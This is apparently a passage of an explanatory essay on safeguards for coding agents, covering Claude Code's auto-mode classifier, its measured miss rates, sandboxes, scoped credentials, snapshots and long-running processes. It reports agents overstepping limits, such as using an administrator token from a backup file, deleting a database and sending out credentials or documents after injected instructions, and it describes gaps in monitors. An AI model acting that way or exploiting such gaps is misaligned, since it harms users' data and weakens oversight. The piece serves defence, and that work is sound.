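In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews commands before they run. In the design Anthropic first described, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and leaving out the output keeps hostile text in files and web pages from reaching it. But without this information, the classifier can't check where a name or number came from.

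The classifier doesn't normally review the cache command as written, because the check for disk-wide deletions handles it first. It would review `rm -rf "$CACHE"`, which deletes the folder itself. The classifier can work out the target if the agent assigned the variable earlier in the conversation, but not if the value comes from a settings file. In that case, it should block the command under its default rules. The agent can then retry the deletion with the full path written out, which is also easier for a person or a text rule to check.

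Even with the full path, the classifier has to decide whether the user agreed to the deletion. Its rules block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, which covers both the cached pages and the customers' pictures. A request to "empty the cache" should permit deleting the cached pages but not the pictures. Anthropic found that in most of the classifier's misses, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, one user had asked an agent to clean up a proposed code change, which didn't give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

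The review starts with a quick filter that blocks anything suspicious, and the model then reasons at more length about what the filter has blocked. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone would have wrongly blocked 850, while the full review wrongly blocked about 40. But the longer reasoning also let through more of the dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, the full review missed 17 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the filter alone. With so few cases, the full review's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

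The table gives the error rates from Anthropic and from an outside test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the outside test.

| Test | Actions | Dangerous actions missed (%) | Harmless actions blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | – | 0.4 |
| Real cases of agents exceeding instructions | 52 | 17 | – |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7 | – |
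| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11 | – |
| Outside test with ambiguous permissions | 253 | 81.0 | 19.8 |

Auto mode did so much worse on the outside test largely because the test was built to be hard. It put permitted targets next to forbidden ones to see whether auto mode could tell them apart. Auto mode's design also contributed, because edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached it. For the 160 actions that reached it, the miss rate was 70.3 percent. A user whose agent works close to something it mustn't touch, such as a cache folder beside an uploads folder, should expect a miss rate well above 17 percent.

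Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Its miss rate on attacks from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, fell from 12 to 7 percent after Apollo supplied a set of successful attacks. A separate test of hostile instructions in web pages and other content found no successful attack in auto mode. However, the newest Claude models had resisted 99.9 percent of these attacks even without the classifier, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

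The classifier blocked 800 commands that paid testers had approved, and the testers refused six that it had allowed. Together they stopped 943 of 1,053 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. Review by a tired user therefore added almost nothing, but this is little evidence about a careful user reviewing a few important commands. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

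Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

A classifier that defers to the user can't protect against the user's own mistakes. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much privilege such defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every call that the researchers requested in the user's message. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that asked Claude to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only limits on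 file access and network connections would have prevented this.

The classifier can also fail to answer. Li and colleagues sent five kinds of faulty reply, such as an empty message or a dropped connection, to Claude Code's classifier and to the similar reviewer in Codex CLI. Both products blocked the command every time, but only after retrying for one to three minutes. The Codex reviewer also receives the agent's own justification and stores its verdict in a file that the agent can change. Li and colleagues didn't try to make either product approve a harmful action, so they can't say how easily an agent could influence the decision.

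### Sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox applies the same restrictions however the agent writes a command. When `rm` tries to delete a file, the operating system checks whether the process is allowed to do so. By then the shell has already expanded any variables, and the same check applies if a script or another program tries to delete the file.

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write inside the working directory and blocks changes elsewhere. On Linux, the tool bubblewrap enforces the limits on files, and a relay passes network traffic to a proxy, according to Anthropic. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and controls which addresses a command may contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both kinds of limit. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out login keys it can read. Without file limits, it could change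 files outside the sandbox and gain network access that way.

If `CACHE` is empty, the sandbox protects the home directory and the system's files, but `rm -rf /*` eventually reaches the project, where the sandbox allows deletions. The user could lose the entire project, including git's local history. If `CACHE` points to the uploads folder, the sandbox doesn't help, because that folder is also inside the project.

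Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allows finer limits. It runs commands in a virtual machine and can open a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last setting would stop the cache command in all three cases, including the one where the deletion was wanted. It might not stop an agent from overwriting a file's contents, which can be just as destructive.

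Sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent, according to Anthropic. Since the paid testers refused dangerous commands more often early in a session, users who see fewer prompts may also give each one more attention, although Anthropic hasn't reported testing this.

Users have to configure a sandbox for each new need, and commands that require access to the network or the rest of the computer don't run inside it without an exception. By default, Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and a broad rule can approve the retry without prompting the user. To prevent these retries, users have to turn on a strict mode.

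An exception can also allow more than its author intended. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, so its sandbox permitted that address. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents through that address to an attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by having a proxy reject any request that didn't carry the session's own token. The isolation software had worked as designed, and the fault was in Anthropic's own proxy.

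### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A local sandbox can't limit what a remote service does with a valid request. If the application keeps its cache with a cloud provider, the agent deletes it by sending a request with an access token, and the provider checks only whether the token allows the deletion. A token limited to the cache would protect the uploads even if the agent misread the variable and tried to delete them.

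Agents may also use credentials that nobody meant to give them. In one run reported in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, an agent in OpenCode tried to clear a lock with every credential it could reach, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate refused each attempt. At PocketOS, an agent also found a powerful token in an unrelated file, but there was no gate to stop it from using the token on the database.

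Environment variables are a poor place to store tokens. Li and colleagues found that under Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a process can read the variables of another process that belongs to the same user. When they asked agents to read a secret this way, the Codex CLI agent printed it in all five runs, and the Claude Code agent did so in all but one. The Gemini CLI agent always masked the secret, but the model did this without the harness requiring it.

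A safer design keeps the powerful credential outside the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, git inside the sandbox uses a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing to the agreed branch, then adds the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. Because the agent never has the real token, it can't use that token for anything else.

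If a token expires after an hour, an agent that finds it in an old file a month later can't use it. Expiry doesn't prevent a fast deletion while the token is still valid, and the one at PocketOS took nine seconds.

### Snapshots and backups

Undo is the only safeguard that doesn't require anyone to recognise the danger in advance. OpenDev logs the last 50 file operations along with each file's earlier contents. The log covers only changes made through the agent's file tools, so it doesn't include deletions made with `rm`.

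OpenDev also saves a snapshot of the project at every step in which the agent changes files, using a hidden git repository separate from the user's own. An undo command compares the current files with the snapshot and restores any that have changed, including those changed by shell commands.

The snapshots leave out the project's git-ignored files. These commonly include caches, which a program can rebuild, but often also uploaded pictures, local databases and files with passwords. If the cache command deleted the uploads folder, the snapshot might contain the source code but not the pictures. The snapshot also wouldn't cover files elsewhere in the home directory. If the snapshots are on the same disk under the same account, an unsandboxed `rm -rf /*` can delete them too.

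A backup on another machine, protected by a credential the agent doesn't have, avoids these problems. It restores the files as they were at the last copy, so a user with nightly backups could lose a day's work. It can't reverse effects outside the files, such as an email the agent has sent. Li and colleagues list reliable rollback among the most urgent gaps in today's agents, and point out that nobody has settled what it would mean to undo such an effect.

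### Processes that outlive their approval

An approval prompt or classifier checks a command when it starts, but a background process can act for as long as it runs. Suppose the user approves a loop that empties the cache every hour:

```
while true; do rm -rf "${CACHE:?}"/*; sleep 3600; done &
```

If a user approves a loop that deletes the files in a folder every hour, that one approval permits 24 deletions a day. If a colleague starts saving invoices in the same folder a week later, the loop deletes those too, without another approval prompt.

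Withdrawing permission for a command doesn't stop a process that is already running. In Claude Code, a new rule takes effect with the agent's next tool call. The user has to end the process and check that it has stopped, because some products' stop functions fail and some products leave processes running when they exit.

Operating-system limits continue to apply after a command has been approved. Claude Code's sandbox covers the programs that a command starts as well as the command itself, so a loop started by a command stays sandboxed. If the loop relied on a short-lived token, the token would stop working when it expired, unless something renewed it. Auto mode's default rules are also meant to prevent the agent from setting up scheduled jobs that would run after the session.

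Saved sessions raise a similar problem. Li and colleagues found that a resumed session doesn't restore the earlier permission mode, which is safer, but that Claude Code keeps its scheduled tasks. They recommend that products request approval again before restoring a schedule. The same idea would suit background processes. A harness could give each approval an expiry time, then stop the process or request approval again when it expires.

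### Isolation or a person in the loop

Terminal-Bench's developers removed approvals from Terminus because they wanted to measure what a model can do alone, and because each test runs in a container with nothing valuable in it. They still called the security concerns behind approvals "well-placed". In 2025 they expected agents like Terminus to soon be trustworthy outside a sandbox, but the deletions of 2026 suggest that this was too optimistic.

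Companies that sell coding agents can't rely on an empty container, because users want the agent to work on their real files. Anthropic's chat product runs code in a temporary container, where an agent can do little damage but also can't reach the user's files. Claude Code instead started with access to the user's computer and asked the user for permission before each risky action. Anthropic considered this reasonable because most Claude Code users were developers who could read a shell command. Cowork's users often can't, so Anthropic chose a virtual machine for that product.

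Anthropic has since also moved away from approval prompts. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the classifier as a compromise between approving every command and skipping all checks, and in August 2026 it became the default on most of the company's plans. Users still get a prompt after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

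The measurements support this shift for routine commands, where users approve nearly everything, but they don't justify removing the person from rare, irreversible decisions. The 39 percent rejection rate for plans suggests that people are more useful when judging a whole plan than when judging its hundredth command. A user who reads "empty the folder named in `CACHE`" in a plan has time to ask which folder that is.

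Experienced users of Claude Code approve commands automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works when an agent drifts off course over many steps. But a recursive delete can finish before the user has read the command, so experienced users depend more on sandboxes and backups than new users do.
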